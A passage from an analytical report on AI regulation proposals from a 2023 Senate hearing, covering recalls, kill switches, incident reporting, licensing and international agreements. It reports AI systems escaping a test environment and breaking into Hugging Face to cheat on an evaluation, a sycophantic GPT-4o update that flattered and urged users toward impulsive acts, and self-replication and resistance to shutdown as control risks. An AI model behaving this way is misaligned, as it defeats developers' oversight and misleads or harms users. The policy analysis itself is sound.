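4. Systems that break the rules must be recalled from the market.

Governments have since adopted parts of the first two. The EU's AI Act has required chatbots to identify themselves as machines since August 2026, unless that is obvious. Since 2019, California has banned bots from posing as people to sell something or influence a vote. On killing, Russell suggested in writing that computers should not control any device designed to injure people. This simple rule would also ban guided missiles whose targets people have chosen. A narrower version has had more success. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

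### Which behaviours would trigger a recall

In his written testimony, Russell called for the immediate withdrawal of any system that shows unacceptable behaviour, possibly with a fine for the provider. His main examples were

- copying itself;
- breaking into other computers;
- guiding people in the development of biological or chemical weapons;
- defaming real people.

He added that another rule might cover systems that reveal secret or proprietary information from their training data.

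The first two are warning signs of a loss of control, even if nobody gets hurt. Defamation was the clearest case of actual harm in 2023. ChatGPT had invented a sexual harassment finding against an American law professor and a bribery conviction against an Australian mayor.

In the printed record, Russell said "recalled", but *AI Regulation*, the text of his statement published by his research centre, uses "removed from the market". EU law distinguishes a withdrawal, which stops further supply, from a recall, which also covers copies that customers already have. A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can do both in one action, but nobody can recall model weights that have been published.

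### The termination obligation

Unlike recall, which applies to a product, the kill switch is for a system that is doing something dangerous right now. In writing, Russell called it a "termination obligation", a term he took from guidelines that the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research and advocacy group, published in 2018. Under those guidelines, an institution must shut down an AI system once people can no longer control it, but by then shutting it down may be impossible. Russell's version starts earlier, by requiring the provider to build in a shutdown mechanism, demonstrate that it works, and use it when certain conditions occur, such as self-replication.

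The duty also covers copies of the system and any "derived active artefacts" it has created. These might include a program the model wrote and left running, or a second model it trained. They would keep running if the provider shut down only the original.

Copies are the hardest part to deal with. A company can stop every copy on its own servers, but not those on other people's computers. It could design the model to stop unless it receives a new electronic key every hour. But anyone who controls the computer can remove that check, and a system capable of spreading across the internet might be able to remove it too. In practice, the company would have to detect the first copy before there were many more.

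California came close to adopting a similar rule in SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. Before training a large model, developers would have needed the ability to carry out a "full shutdown". The bill avoided the problem of stray copies by covering only copies the developer controlled.

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is a good test of Russell's rules. Kahn and Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out* that OpenAI's models escaped from a secure test environment to cheat on an evaluation. The third rule would have required OpenAI to shut down the running copies at once, which would have caused little disruption because they were only doing a test.

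The fourth rule is harder to apply. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI says its own AI models broke out of testing* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol was OpenAI's latest public model, but that the models in the test were less inclined than usual to refuse hacking requests. If a "system" means the weights, Russell's rule would have removed a public product because of what an altered version did. If it means the weights together with their safeguards, the public version had not broken any rule. The second definition is fairer to users, but using it would mean disregarding strong evidence of what the model can do once someone gets round its safeguards. The other model could not be recalled because it was not on the market.

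### Turning private money towards safety

Russell told the senators that no government agency could match the private money going into AI. He wanted recall partly because it would give companies a strong reason to spend their own money on understanding their systems, or on redesigning them to be understandable. A company that had to keep its system off the market until it could show that the violation would never happen again might go out of business.

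He supported the first step with two comparisons to the National Science Foundation (NSF), the US agency that funds basic research in most sciences. The NSF's 2023 budget was about $9.9 billion.

| Where Russell said it | Private investment in AGI | NSF budget for the same period | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech | $10 billion a month | about $0.8 billion | 12 |
| Writing, citing Hogarth | $20 billion in the first quarter of 2023 | about $2.5 billion | 8 |

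Russell fairly described both ratios as about ten. But the two investment figures do not agree, since $20 billion a quarter is about $6.7 billion a month. The spoken comparison is also easy to misunderstand, because Russell did not say that he meant the NSF's monthly budget. The NSF spends about as much in a year as he thought AGI start-ups received in one month. A single quarter can also be unusual. Microsoft's investment in OpenAI that January, which news reports put at $10 billion over several years, may account for half of Hogarth's total.

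Russell's point that public research funding was far smaller still holds. It is less certain that the threat of a recall would lead companies to fund safety research. Suppose a chatbot earns $1 billion a month and its maker expects a 10% chance each year of a six-month recall. The expected loss is $600 million a year, so the company should be willing to spend up to that much to eliminate the risk. That would pay for a great deal of research, but the company might find it cheaper to add filters, hire lawyers or conceal violations.

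A regulator can also be reluctant to impose a very severe penalty. If hospitals and government offices depended on a model, withdrawing it would also cause harm, and its maker would know that. The threat of withdrawal would probably work best on a company with a valuable product that customers could replace fairly easily. It would do little to deter a start-up with nothing to lose.

### "Never again" at 100 million conversations a day

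The condition for returning to the market is the weakest part of the proposal. Suppose a chatbot has 100 million conversations a day and breaks one of the rules once in every ten million, or ten times a day. If the company makes it a hundred times safer, it still breaks a rule every ten days. To have a 95% chance of getting through a year without a violation, the company would have to cut the rate to about one in 700 billion conversations.

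A popular chatbot could realistically have 100 million conversations a day. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in spring 2025, and they would reach that volume by averaging 1.4 conversations a week each. No company could honestly promise "never again" at that scale, so a regulator that required the promise would have to either keep every popular chatbot off the market or accept a promise it knew to be false.

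Regulators could instead set a maximum rate of violations. The nuclear standard that Russell praised works this way, since it permits a very small chance of a major accident. But violations would be hard to count. A monitoring program that wrongly flagged one conversation in a thousand would produce 100,000 false alarms a day, and staff would have to find the ten real violations among them. A company that looked less carefully would also find fewer violations and so appear safer.

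The incident rate that triggers a recall should depend on the severity of the harm. The US Food and Drug Administration sorts recalls into three classes, from products that may well cause death or serious injury to those unlikely to harm anyone. A similar scheme for AI might treat one confirmed case of substantial help with a biological weapon as grounds for restricting a model immediately. A false statement about a person could lead to a correction, and to a recall only if such statements were common and the company failed to reduce them. Self-replication outside a test would belong in the most serious class even if it did no damage, because the next copy might be harder to stop.

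Russell expected developers to complain that his rules were too hard to follow. He said they might argue that language models have no notion of truth and are only trying to help, and answered, "This is no excuse." In his written testimony he also objected to OpenAI's advice to avoid high-stakes uses of its models, because it leaves safety to users, many of whom may have little interest in protecting others.

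Russell is right that difficulty does not excuse harm. A drug company can't keep selling a dangerous medicine just because chemistry is hard. But setting a maximum rate is a decision about how much risk the public should accept in return for a useful product, and the government can make it without considering companies' convenience. Russell's rule makes more sense if the aim is to force developers to abandon language models for designs that they can prove safe. He hoped for such designs, but nobody yet knows how to build a general-purpose system that is provably safe.

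### When the tests prove wrong

Amodei wanted recall as a backup for his testing regime because he expected the tests to be wrong at least once, "and unfortunately, perhaps repeatedly". When Blumenthal asked whether the law should require shutdown mechanisms, which Microsoft called "safety brakes", Amodei agreed but described a way of "recalling things" or "modifying things". Including modification matters because a company can often fix a hosted model without withdrawing it from all users.

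In 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that tried too hard to please users. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the update, released on 25 April, flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began restoring an earlier version on 28 April. In a blog post, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) quotes the company's admission that its tests before release had generally looked good. He thought its biggest mistake was to trust automated tests and user trials over the people who had tried the model and felt that something was off.

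The episode supports Amodei's argument, because the tests were wrong and OpenAI found out only after release. Russell's list does not include encouraging people to act on impulse, so a regulator that could recall models only for listed behaviours would have had no power to act.

Blumenthal doubted that recalls would work. He and Hawley had both been state attorneys general, and he remembered that many consumers did nothing after a recall. He wanted "a cop on the beat" with real enforcement powers. His doubt applies well to cars, whose owners have to take them to a garage, but much less to hosted AI. OpenAI could replace GPT-4o without its users having to do anything.

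Users of hosted models are more likely to resist a recall than to ignore it. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, then brought the model back for paying customers within days because so many people complained. Russell had noted in 2023 that millions of people relied on chatbots as their main emotional contact and could be hurt by a software update. A regulator would have to expect such complaints even when a recall was justified.

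The EU now has the strongest legal power of this kind. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can require the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it. The Commission gained the power to enforce the Act's rules on these models only in August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover. No American law gives a federal agency a specific power to recall an AI model, though some bills in Congress would let the government block a model.

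### Reporting incidents

A regulator can't order a recall if it doesn't know what went wrong. Blumenthal pointed out that the Federal Aviation Administration collects reports of accidents and incidents, which warn consumers, deter companies from selling unsafe products and help officials oversee safety. AI companies had no duty to report incidents, so one that had an "Oh, my God, how did that happen?" moment could keep it secret. All three witnesses supported mandatory reporting, and Russell said it had to come before recall. Amodei did not think mandatory reporting would impede innovation. He said Anthropic was already testing a way to tell other companies about biological risks it found.

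If reporting a violation can lead to a recall, companies have a good reason not to look for violations. Aviation partly avoids this problem. Since 1976 NASA has run a confidential system through which pilots and others can report mistakes, and the Federal Aviation Administration generally waives penalties for unintentional violations if they report promptly. The waiver does not cover crimes or accidents. AI law could similarly be lenient with companies that report near misses quickly and severely penalize those that hide them.

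Several governments have adopted reporting rules since the hearing.

| Law | What the largest developers must report | Deadline | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Serious incidents, such as a death, serious harm to health or property, or disruption of critical infrastructure | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code | In effect since August 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incidents, most of which involve death or injury | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | In effect since January 2026 |
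| New York's RAISE Act | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

Illinois has also passed a law that includes incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

California's SB 53 failed its first well-known test when two AI models broke into another company, Hugging Face. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) recounts that the state said the break-in did not meet the threshold for a report. Under the law, a loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. Deception of the developer can count without an injury, but only if it shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to produce it. Russell wanted this kind of break-in to trigger an immediate shutdown, but SB 53 did not require anyone to tell the state about it.

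The vetoed SB 1047 would probably have covered the break-in. It would have given developers 72 hours to report events that increased the risk of critical harm, including a model acting on its own without a user's request. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, told Pho's outlet that Newsom should have signed the earlier one. The EU's voluntary code also fits the break-in better, since it lists serious cybersecurity breaches involving a model and sets a five-day deadline for reporting them.

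OpenAI disclosed the break-in anyway. The next month it asked California to strengthen SB 53 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). In September it disclosed six more incidents and introduced a new internal process for reporting safety problems (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). Ten days later it made another disclosure, which the Associated Press described as the latest in a string (2026, *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites in misbehavior disclosure*).

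OpenAI deserves credit for these disclosures, which suggest that companies will not always hide their worst incidents. But the disclosures also make OpenAI look worse than any competitor that had similar incidents and kept quiet. A legal duty to report incidents would remove that disadvantage, which may be one reason OpenAI asked for a stronger law.

A lower threshold would produce many more reports. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) lists how to triage incident information among the choices that will shape California's approach for years, and argues that the state must make sure enough information on serious incidents reaches the government. One possible answer, again from aviation, is to collect near misses in large numbers but investigate only the most serious or most common kinds. A break-in at another company would be serious enough to investigate under almost any scheme.

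### Lawsuits as a check on regulators

Blumenthal proposed supplementing a regulator with private rights of action, which let people who have been harmed sue a company themselves. He said that agencies often "become captive of the industries they're supposed to regulate", and the witnesses nodded. Hawley had said in his opening statement that rights mean nothing if people can't go to court to enforce them. Neither senator mentioned that a court can also order a company to hand over internal documents, which may reveal what it knew about a danger.

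Russell gave the national Do Not Call list as an example of weak enforcement. Companies may not make sales calls to people on the list, but he estimated that there were "hundreds of billions, or possibly a trillion" violations a year. His estimate was far too high. A trillion would be about eight calls a day for every person in the United States, and the call-blocking company YouMail counted about 50 billion automated calls of all kinds in 2022, many of them legal.

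The example is awkward for Blumenthal's proposal, because people can already sue over these calls, usually for $500 each. The calls continue largely because the callers are hard to find. That would be less of a problem with a large AI company, but a serious one with an anonymous person running a downloaded model.

Proving harm is another obstacle. Russell's written testimony mentions an American radio host who was suing OpenAI because ChatGPT had falsely claimed that he was accused of embezzlement. Russell thought that a system that defames people in this way should be removed from the market. In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI and awarded no damages, partly because the journalist who received the false claim had not believed it and ChatGPT carried warnings about errors.

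State lawmakers have given private lawsuits limited scope in the new AI safety laws. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that California dropped liability provisions before passing SB 53. Only the state's attorney general can seek the law's penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A company with the invented chatbot that earns $1 billion a month would earn that in about 45 minutes. The EU, by contrast, is making it easier for people to sue over defective software, including AI, through a revised directive that applies to products sold after 9 December 2026. The directive covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but not reputational harm.

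## A national regulator, international agreements and defensive research

An official body has to order recalls and receive incident reports, and in 2023 no federal agency had that job for AI. Bengio and Russell wanted Congress to create one. They also wanted the agency to represent the United States in talks on worldwide rules, since a national agency has little power over developers abroad. Bengio expected some people to break even worldwide rules, so he also asked for research on defences.

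### One agency, or whichever is fastest

Both professors argued that a law can't list every protection in advance. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript, Bengio said nobody yet knew what the rules should be in one, two or three years. Russell cited the EU's AI Act, whose drafters had not been thinking about large language models and had to add a new section for them. An agency that could write rules could adapt sooner.

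Bengio pointed to Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, which set broad objectives and left the details to later regulations. Critics complained that it left too much to those regulations, and the bill lapsed in January 2025 when the parliamentary session ended. An American law of this kind would face another difficulty, because in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024) the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' interpretations of unclear laws. Congress can still give an agency broad powers over AI, but it has to do so explicitly.

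The professors also thought the United States needed a single representative abroad. Bengio said that ten agencies might each usefully regulate some form of AI, but one had to coordinate with other countries. Recent events suggest that an AI agency isn't essential for this. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent worked with Chinese officials in September on a channel for AI incidents. An agency would probably still help, because people who understand AI have to decide what to send through the channel.

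Russell told Hawley that AI would eventually produce most of the country's economic output and therefore needed an overall regulator. The same prediction could equally support leaving oversight to existing agencies, because if AI does much of the work in hospitals, banks and aircraft, the agencies that already oversee those industries will know the most about what can go wrong there. A new agency makes more sense for frontier models themselves, which no existing regulator covers.

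Amodei was "very agnostic" about whether to create an agency or extend the powers of an existing one, as long as it happened fast. The history of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau suggests he was right to worry about speed. Congress approved the bureau in July 2010, it opened a year later, and its main mortgage rules took effect in January 2014. At the same pace, an AI agency approved on the day of the hearing would have had its main rules in force in January 2027, after the period Amodei was most worried about. The three bills now in Congress would put a new regulator inside an existing department, as a compromise between the two options.

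### Who would need a licence

Bengio wanted licences for companies and people with access to highly capable systems. He compared them to the rules for passenger jets and security clearances, which limit access to a few people chosen for their skill and trustworthiness. Licence holders would have to assess and reduce possible harms and allow independent audits. He also wanted criminal law to restrict or prohibit systems with dangerous capabilities.

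Russell wanted to license AI providers. He compared them with restaurants, which need permits and government-mandated training for every employee. The comparison shows that such requirements need not keep people out of a business. But health inspectors have specific standards for a safe kitchen, such as the refrigerator's temperature. Nobody has a similar standard for a safe model, so for now a licence could certify only a company's security, testing and staff.

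China already has something close to a licensing system. Since August 2023, companies there have had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before offering the public a chatbot that could influence opinion. Hundreds of services have registered, so licensing can work without stopping an industry. But the assessment is largely about political content, and whoever issues licences can use them for purposes unrelated to safety.

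Hawley mainly feared that a few corporations would control AI, and licences could make this worse. The effect depends on what the licence covers. If a licence to train frontier models cost a company $10 million in staff and audits, and the training run cost $500 million, the licence would add 2%, which would hardly deter anyone who could afford the run. A licence to use trained models would have a much larger effect. Bengio wanted only licence holders to have access to the source code and weights of the most advanced models, which would end open release of those models. Universities and small companies would then depend on whatever the large developers chose to sell them.

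Bengio proposed a remedy for this problem in writing, though he did not mention it at the hearing. He wanted a substantial fraction of the licensed organisations to have a duty to spread the benefits, through public funding, public-good objectives or both. This addresses Hawley's fear more directly than anything the witnesses told him in person. But Bengio did not specify the fraction, and a public laboratory would need a budget close to those of the leading companies to keep up with them.

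Industry can also capture a regulator, as Blumenthal warned. He proposed private lawsuits as a check, but he wanted the same body to police AI and fund innovation, which might add to the danger. The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress split it up in 1974, partly because critics thought the promotion had weakened the regulation. Blumenthal mostly meant funding the AI equivalent of seat belts and air bags, which is less of a conflict. Still, an agency that has funded a safety method may be slow to admit that it doesn't work.

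### Safety rules for every country

Bengio told the senators that every country should follow some basic safety rules, which the United States should first agree on with China. He wanted the rules to be worldwide because someone who could not build a dangerous system in the United States might build it elsewhere, and computer and biological viruses both cross borders. He also said the United States should work with its allies on countermeasures, his term for defences against rogue AI.

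In writing, he called for a treaty and a United Nations agency "akin to the IAEA", the International Atomic Energy Agency. The IAEA's inspectors check that countries are not diverting nuclear material from power stations to weapons. They can do this because the material is physical and scarce. The agency treats eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb, and inspectors can weigh it. They could not do the same with model weights, because anyone can copy them and leave the original unchanged. AI chips are the nearest equivalent, because inspectors could count them and check roughly how much computing they had done.

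A bigger difference is that the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty requires full inspections only of members without nuclear weapons, and exempts the five nuclear powers it recognises. An AI treaty would have to do the reverse, because the United States and China have the models that most need inspecting. The 1968 treaty also depends on countries staying in it. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

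Bengio's plan for enforcement is closer to the system used in aviation. He wanted domestic regulators to enforce minimum global standards, with trade barriers against countries that did not comply. The International Civil Aviation Organization, one of the regulatory models Russell listed, sets standards and audits national regulators, not airlines. If the United States finds that a country's regulator does not meet those standards, that country's airlines cannot add new American routes. Such pressure could work on an AI company that wants foreign customers. It would have little effect on a military laboratory or a company that keeps its best model for its own staff.

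Russell thought agreement was possible because every state has an interest in keeping AI safe and under human control. He pointed to the agreements on nuclear safety and on CFCs, the gases that damaged the ozone layer. The 1987 treaty on CFCs is encouraging because it restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and nearly every country eventually joined. But manufacturers could replace CFCs at a bearable cost, while nobody has a safer substitute that does everything a frontier model does. Even countries that want the same outcome can also each hope that others will slow down instead.

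Russell's argument best supports a narrow agreement. A government may want a more powerful AI than its rival has, but it gains nothing from one that nobody controls. Each side would therefore give up less by accepting rules on containing models during tests, preventing them from copying themselves and warning other countries of an escape than by accepting a limit on capability. Bengio's treaty would also have covered fairness, but he acknowledged that cultures differ widely on it, so leaving it out would make an agreement with China easier.

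### What a hundredfold reduction would require

Bengio's estimate that regulation could make a rogue AI about 100 times less likely only makes sense if the rules apply to almost everyone. If the rules made every covered developer 100 times safer and had no effect on anyone else, the fraction of the original risk remaining would be (1 − *s*) + *s*/100, where *s* is the covered developers' share of that risk.

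| Share of the risk that the rules reach | Risk that remains | Overall reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50.5% | about 2 times |
| 90% | 10.9% | about 9 times |
| 99% | 2.0% | about 50 times |
| 100% | 1% | 100 times |

However strict, an American law that covered only half the risk could therefore cut the total by about half at most. This is a good argument for including China, but it also makes Bengio's estimate of a hundredfold reduction look optimistic, because he expected bad actors to ignore the rules. His written testimony does not include this figure, and he gave no starting probability. A hundredfold cut would reduce a 10% chance to 0.1%, or one in a thousand to one in 100,000. The estimate is best read as an expression of how much he thought regulation could help.

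### Several laboratories

Bengio wanted countermeasures to come from a network of highly secure laboratories in several countries. AI researchers would work there with experts in national security and in biological and chemical weapons. The laboratories would probably use AI, and he warned that they had to avoid creating "the problem that we're trying to solve". He wanted them to be non-profit so that making money would not compete with defending humanity. He suggested starting with the G7 or the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

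He wanted several laboratories so that they could try different approaches, since nobody knew how to build these defences. He also thought a country might stop being democratic after it joined, and he did not want such a country to be the only one with power over a superhuman AI.

More laboratories also mean more places where something can go wrong. Suppose each has a 20% chance of finding a working defence and a 2% chance of letting a dangerous system escape or be stolen, and that the outcomes are independent. With five laboratories, the chance that at least one succeeds is 67%, but the chance of at least one leak is nearly 10%. These numbers are invented, but they show why Bengio put so much weight on security. A single laboratory can produce a defence that protects everyone or a leak that endangers everyone.

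His two levels of cooperation also conflict. In writing, he wanted neutral laboratories, ideally independent of governments, and a worldwide treaty that covered countermeasures too. At the hearing, he wanted to start with American allies and classify some of the research. China would have good reason to see a secret allied project on superhuman AI as a weapons programme, which would make it harder to agree on safety rules. The allies could reduce this problem by sharing finished defences, such as software fixes and vaccines, and keeping secret only the research that would help an attacker.

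In June 2025 Bengio launched LawZero, a non-profit laboratory in Montreal, with about $30 million from donors. Its main project, Scientist AI, is a system that makes predictions instead of pursuing goals. One use would be to check the actions an AI agent proposes. Scientist AI would estimate the probability that an action causes harm, and a program would block the action if the estimate was too high.

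The design follows from Bengio's argument about shutdown, because a system that isn't trying to achieve anything in the world has no reason to resist being switched off. But the guard has to understand the plans of an agent that may be more capable than it is. Someone could also turn Scientist AI into an agent. Bengio testified that this is easy to do with a chatbot, citing AutoGPT as evidence. LawZero is non-profit and focused on safety, as he proposed in 2023, but it is one laboratory, without the multilateral oversight he wanted.

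### A CERN for AI safety, and how to pay for it

Russell described another kind of research body, which he credited to "some observers". It would resemble CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, whose member states share the cost and whose founding convention bars military work and requires it to publish its results. The AI version could coordinate and fund research in many places, share the results and advise regulators, and Russell did not think it needed a central site. He expected all states to benefit, so the body would not have to exclude China. It fits the open safety research that Bengio also wanted, and could operate alongside the secure laboratories.

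Bengio told the senators that the world should spend at least as much on safety as on making AI more capable. At Russell's figure of $10 billion a month for AGI start-ups, that would have been at least $120 billion a year. In writing, Bengio compared the necessary effort to the space programme, which would imply much less spending. Apollo cost about $257 billion in 2020 dollars over 14 years, or less than $20 billion a year.

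Safety researchers could not have used $120 billion in 2023, when an estimated few hundred people worked full-time on the technical problems. Much of the spending on AI capabilities goes to chips, though, which safety researchers also need to experiment on frontier models. A large sum could probably have helped soonest by paying for computing power.

Equal spending would also be hard to verify. Reinforcement learning from human feedback makes a chatbot both safer and more useful, so a company could count the same work as either. Bengio gave no reason for a one-to-one ratio. His broader point, that safety received far too little funding, was much easier to defend. He praised Britain's AI task force as an example of how to begin. Its initial budget was £100 million. By Russell's estimate, AGI start-ups received that much in less than ten hours.

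### Russell's view of China

Blumenthal asked which countries were closest to the United States in AI. Russell named Britain first, mostly for its basic research and for DeepMind, Google's London laboratory. He had visited China a month earlier and thought Americans had slightly overstated the threat. He said Chinese developers had mostly built "copycat systems" that were not nearly as good as American ones. They were very good at recognising people by face, voice and gait, but not close in reasoning or planning. He estimated that state security was the main customer for about 40 of the top 50 Chinese AI start-ups honoured at an awards event. He also thought the government was ruining a fairly good academic sector by setting targets for the number of papers.

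This was a fair description of Chinese chatbots in July 2023 but became outdated within two years. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 in mathematics and programming, and explained how it had trained the model. Russell had thought China was well behind in reasoning, among other areas. "Copycat" may still be partly right, if Anthropic's accusations of distillation are true. Russell was also right that China relied more on public money and America on private investment.

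Because of China's progress, American rules alone now cover fewer of the leading developers than they would have in 2023. A treaty with China has therefore become more important since Bengio proposed it.

### What governments have agreed since the hearing

Russell wanted governments to outline an agreement before a summit that Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, had proposed for December 2023. Sunak held it in November instead, at Bletchley Park, and three more summits have followed.

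| Summit | Main result | American and Chinese positions |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Declaration on serious risks from frontier AI | Both signed |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Ministers' statement on safety; promises by 16 companies | The United States signed the statement; China did not |
| Paris, February 2025 | Declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI | China signed; the United States did not |
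| New Delhi, February 2026 | Declaration on spreading AI's benefits | Both endorsed it |

The promises made in Seoul went further than the White House commitments of July 2023. The 16 companies, including the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below limits they set themselves, but the promises were voluntary. Later summits paid less attention to catastrophic risk, and the declaration that the United States and China both endorsed in New Delhi was mainly about AI's benefits.

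The most useful result of the Bletchley summit may be Bengio's International AI Safety Report, which gives governments a common account of the evidence but recommends no policies. In August 2025, the United Nations created a 40-member scientific panel to do similar work, along with a yearly dialogue between governments. The United States voted against appointing the panel's members. The report and the panel provide some of the information that Bengio's proposed UN agency would need, but neither comes with the agency's powers to inspect and make rules.

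In November 2024 the United States, Britain, Canada, Japan and several other governments launched a network of AI safety institutes, which has since run joint tests of models. Its membership resembles that of the alliance Bengio had in mind, but the institutes mainly measure risks and do not run the secure laboratories he proposed.

American and Chinese officials first met to discuss AI in Geneva in May 2024. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports another meeting this September, the first within the two countries' trade talks. Later that month, during Xi's visit to Washington, they agreed to continue the dialogue and open a communication channel for AI incidents. According to Berkowitz, the White House announced that both sides would call the technology "super intelligence". *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency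 Xinhua, still calls it artificial intelligence.

The channel could be valuable if a developer lost control of a model. If an American model broke into a Chinese network on its own, as OpenAI's models did at Hugging Face, the United States could warn China that the intrusion was not an attack. But Berkowitz notes that it is unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other. Without an agreed list, a government could easily decide that an embarrassing escape was not serious enough to report.

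Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, their third meeting of the year (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi wanted AI to remain under human control. In 2023 many Americans had argued against strict rules on the grounds that China would never accept them, but now Xi is asking for cooperation on safety while Trump refuses global rules. Calling for cooperation is easy, however, and Xi has not publicly offered to let foreign inspectors into Chinese laboratories.

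The binding rules on frontier developers come from the European Union, China and a few American states. The EU's AI Act reaches furthest across borders because it applies to any company that offers a model in Europe, using market access much as Bengio suggested. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a binding treaty on AI for signature in September 2024, and the United States signed it. But the treaty binds only countries that ratify it, excludes national security and lets each country choose how to apply it to private companies. No treaty requires a developer to test a frontier model or a government to admit an inspector.

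Eleven days after the Shenzhen meeting, Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, proposed a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. Britain will promote it in 2027 as president of the G20, a group of major economies that includes the United States and China. The G20 works by consensus and its declarations are not legally binding, so unless Trump changes his mind, the compact will probably be another set of voluntary promises.

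## How the senators responded

The witnesses had come mainly to talk about biological weapons and loss of control over AI, and almost everything they asked for needed an act of Congress. But the senators mostly asked about faked videos, large companies, personal data and jobs.

### Twenty questions

The senators asked 20 questions. Blumenthal asked eight, Hawley five, Klobuchar four and Blackburn three. Ossoff did not speak, and the subcommittee's other six members did not attend. The count is based on the transcript in the Senate Judiciary Committee's record, which includes every question. It treats each new subject, with any follow-ups, as one question and leaves out Blumenthal's invitation for closing comments.

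| Subject | First round | Later rounds | Who asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elections | 2 | 0 | Blumenthal, Klobuchar |
| Scams and impersonation | 2 | 0 | Klobuchar |
| Control by large companies | 1 | 0 | Hawley |
| Personal data and social media data | 2 | 1 | Klobuchar, Blackburn, Hawley |
| Livelihoods of musicians and data workers | 1 | 1 | Blackburn, Hawley |
| Regulation and enforcement in general | 1 | 3 | Blackburn, Blumenthal, Hawley |
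| Chips and rival countries | 0 | 2 | Hawley, Blumenthal |
| Loss of control | 0 | 2 | Blumenthal |
| Testers' expertise; open release | 0 | 2 | Blumenthal |
| Total | 9 | 11 | |

Blumenthal asked the only two questions about loss of control, both after the first round. No senator asked a question mainly about biological weapons. The closest was Blumenthal's question about who should test models, in which he used Anthropic's biology study as an example.

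Someone else might divide the subjects differently, and the count does not reflect how long each answer was. It also understates the attention that catastrophic risk received, because the witnesses returned to it when they could. When Hawley asked what Congress should do immediately, Amodei used part of his answer to repeat his warning about biological risks in 2025 and 2026.

No senator asked at the hearing what Anthropic's study had measured or how likely the witnesses thought extinction was. Some may have asked in private. Blumenthal mentioned an earlier conversation with Amodei about testing, and Amodei had offered any senator a more detailed briefing. Blumenthal kept the record open for two weeks for written questions, but the contents page of the printed volume lists no answers. The volume for the subcommittee's September hearing lists answers from all three witnesses.

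### Blumenthal's bombs, seat belts and police

Blumenthal had accepted the warnings before the witnesses spoke. He had read their written testimony, which he called objective and "fact-based", and he opened by saying that the word he kept hearing from the public about AI was "scary". He mentioned extinction, engineered viruses and a system that was "in effect, programmed to resist any turning off". Bengio, however, argued that a system might resist being turned off even if nobody programmed it to.

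He was less careful about dates. In the second round he told the witnesses, "I think all of you agree we're not decades away" from superhuman AI, and suggested it was perhaps a couple of years off. None of them had said that. Amodei's estimate of two to three years was for biological misuse, Bengio's estimate extended to decades, and Russell had given no date. Bengio corrected him, saying it could be a few years but also a couple of decades.

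Blumenthal had combined two dangers that need different defences. He imagined an AI that, acting on its own, created a pandemic virus, decided that Joe Biden should not be the next president or contaminated Washington's water supply. Amodei's evidence was about people getting help from a chatbot. Filters and identity checks can make that harder, but they protect much less against a system that acts by itself. A press release from Blumenthal's office, *Blumenthal Questions Anthropic CEO & Academic Leaders*, repeats his examples without Bengio's correction. It also reduces Amodei's reply to a point about enforcement, although Amodei had said that being able to measure the risk was "really the critical thing".

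Blumenthal's favourite comparison was with Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs and was the subject of a film released four days before the hearing. Russell had told the story of Rutherford and Szilard to warn that a dangerous breakthrough could come suddenly. Blumenthal drew a more hopeful lesson from that history, arguing that the Manhattan Project and the moon landing showed that "we know how to do big things" and that controlling AI should be next.

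Blumenthal also compared AI safety to seat belts and air bags, though he admitted the analogy was imperfect, and he wanted a "cop on the AI beat". The bomb and car comparisons suggest different laws. The US government controlled the bomb from the start, and nobody expected to learn nuclear safety from accidents. Cars were already on the road, and regulators made them safer by studying crashes. The agency Blumenthal described, which would set standards, pay for safety research and punish violations, is much closer to the car model. That model suits fraud and faulty products better than it suits a danger that might be irreversible the first time.

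Blumenthal rejected a pause in AI development as unrealistic because companies were in a "gold rush". Bengio and Russell had signed an open letter in March 2023 asking for a six-month pause, but neither defended it at the hearing. Blumenthal feared mass unemployment as well as extinction. In September he recalled telling Sam Altman that mass unemployment was his own nightmare.

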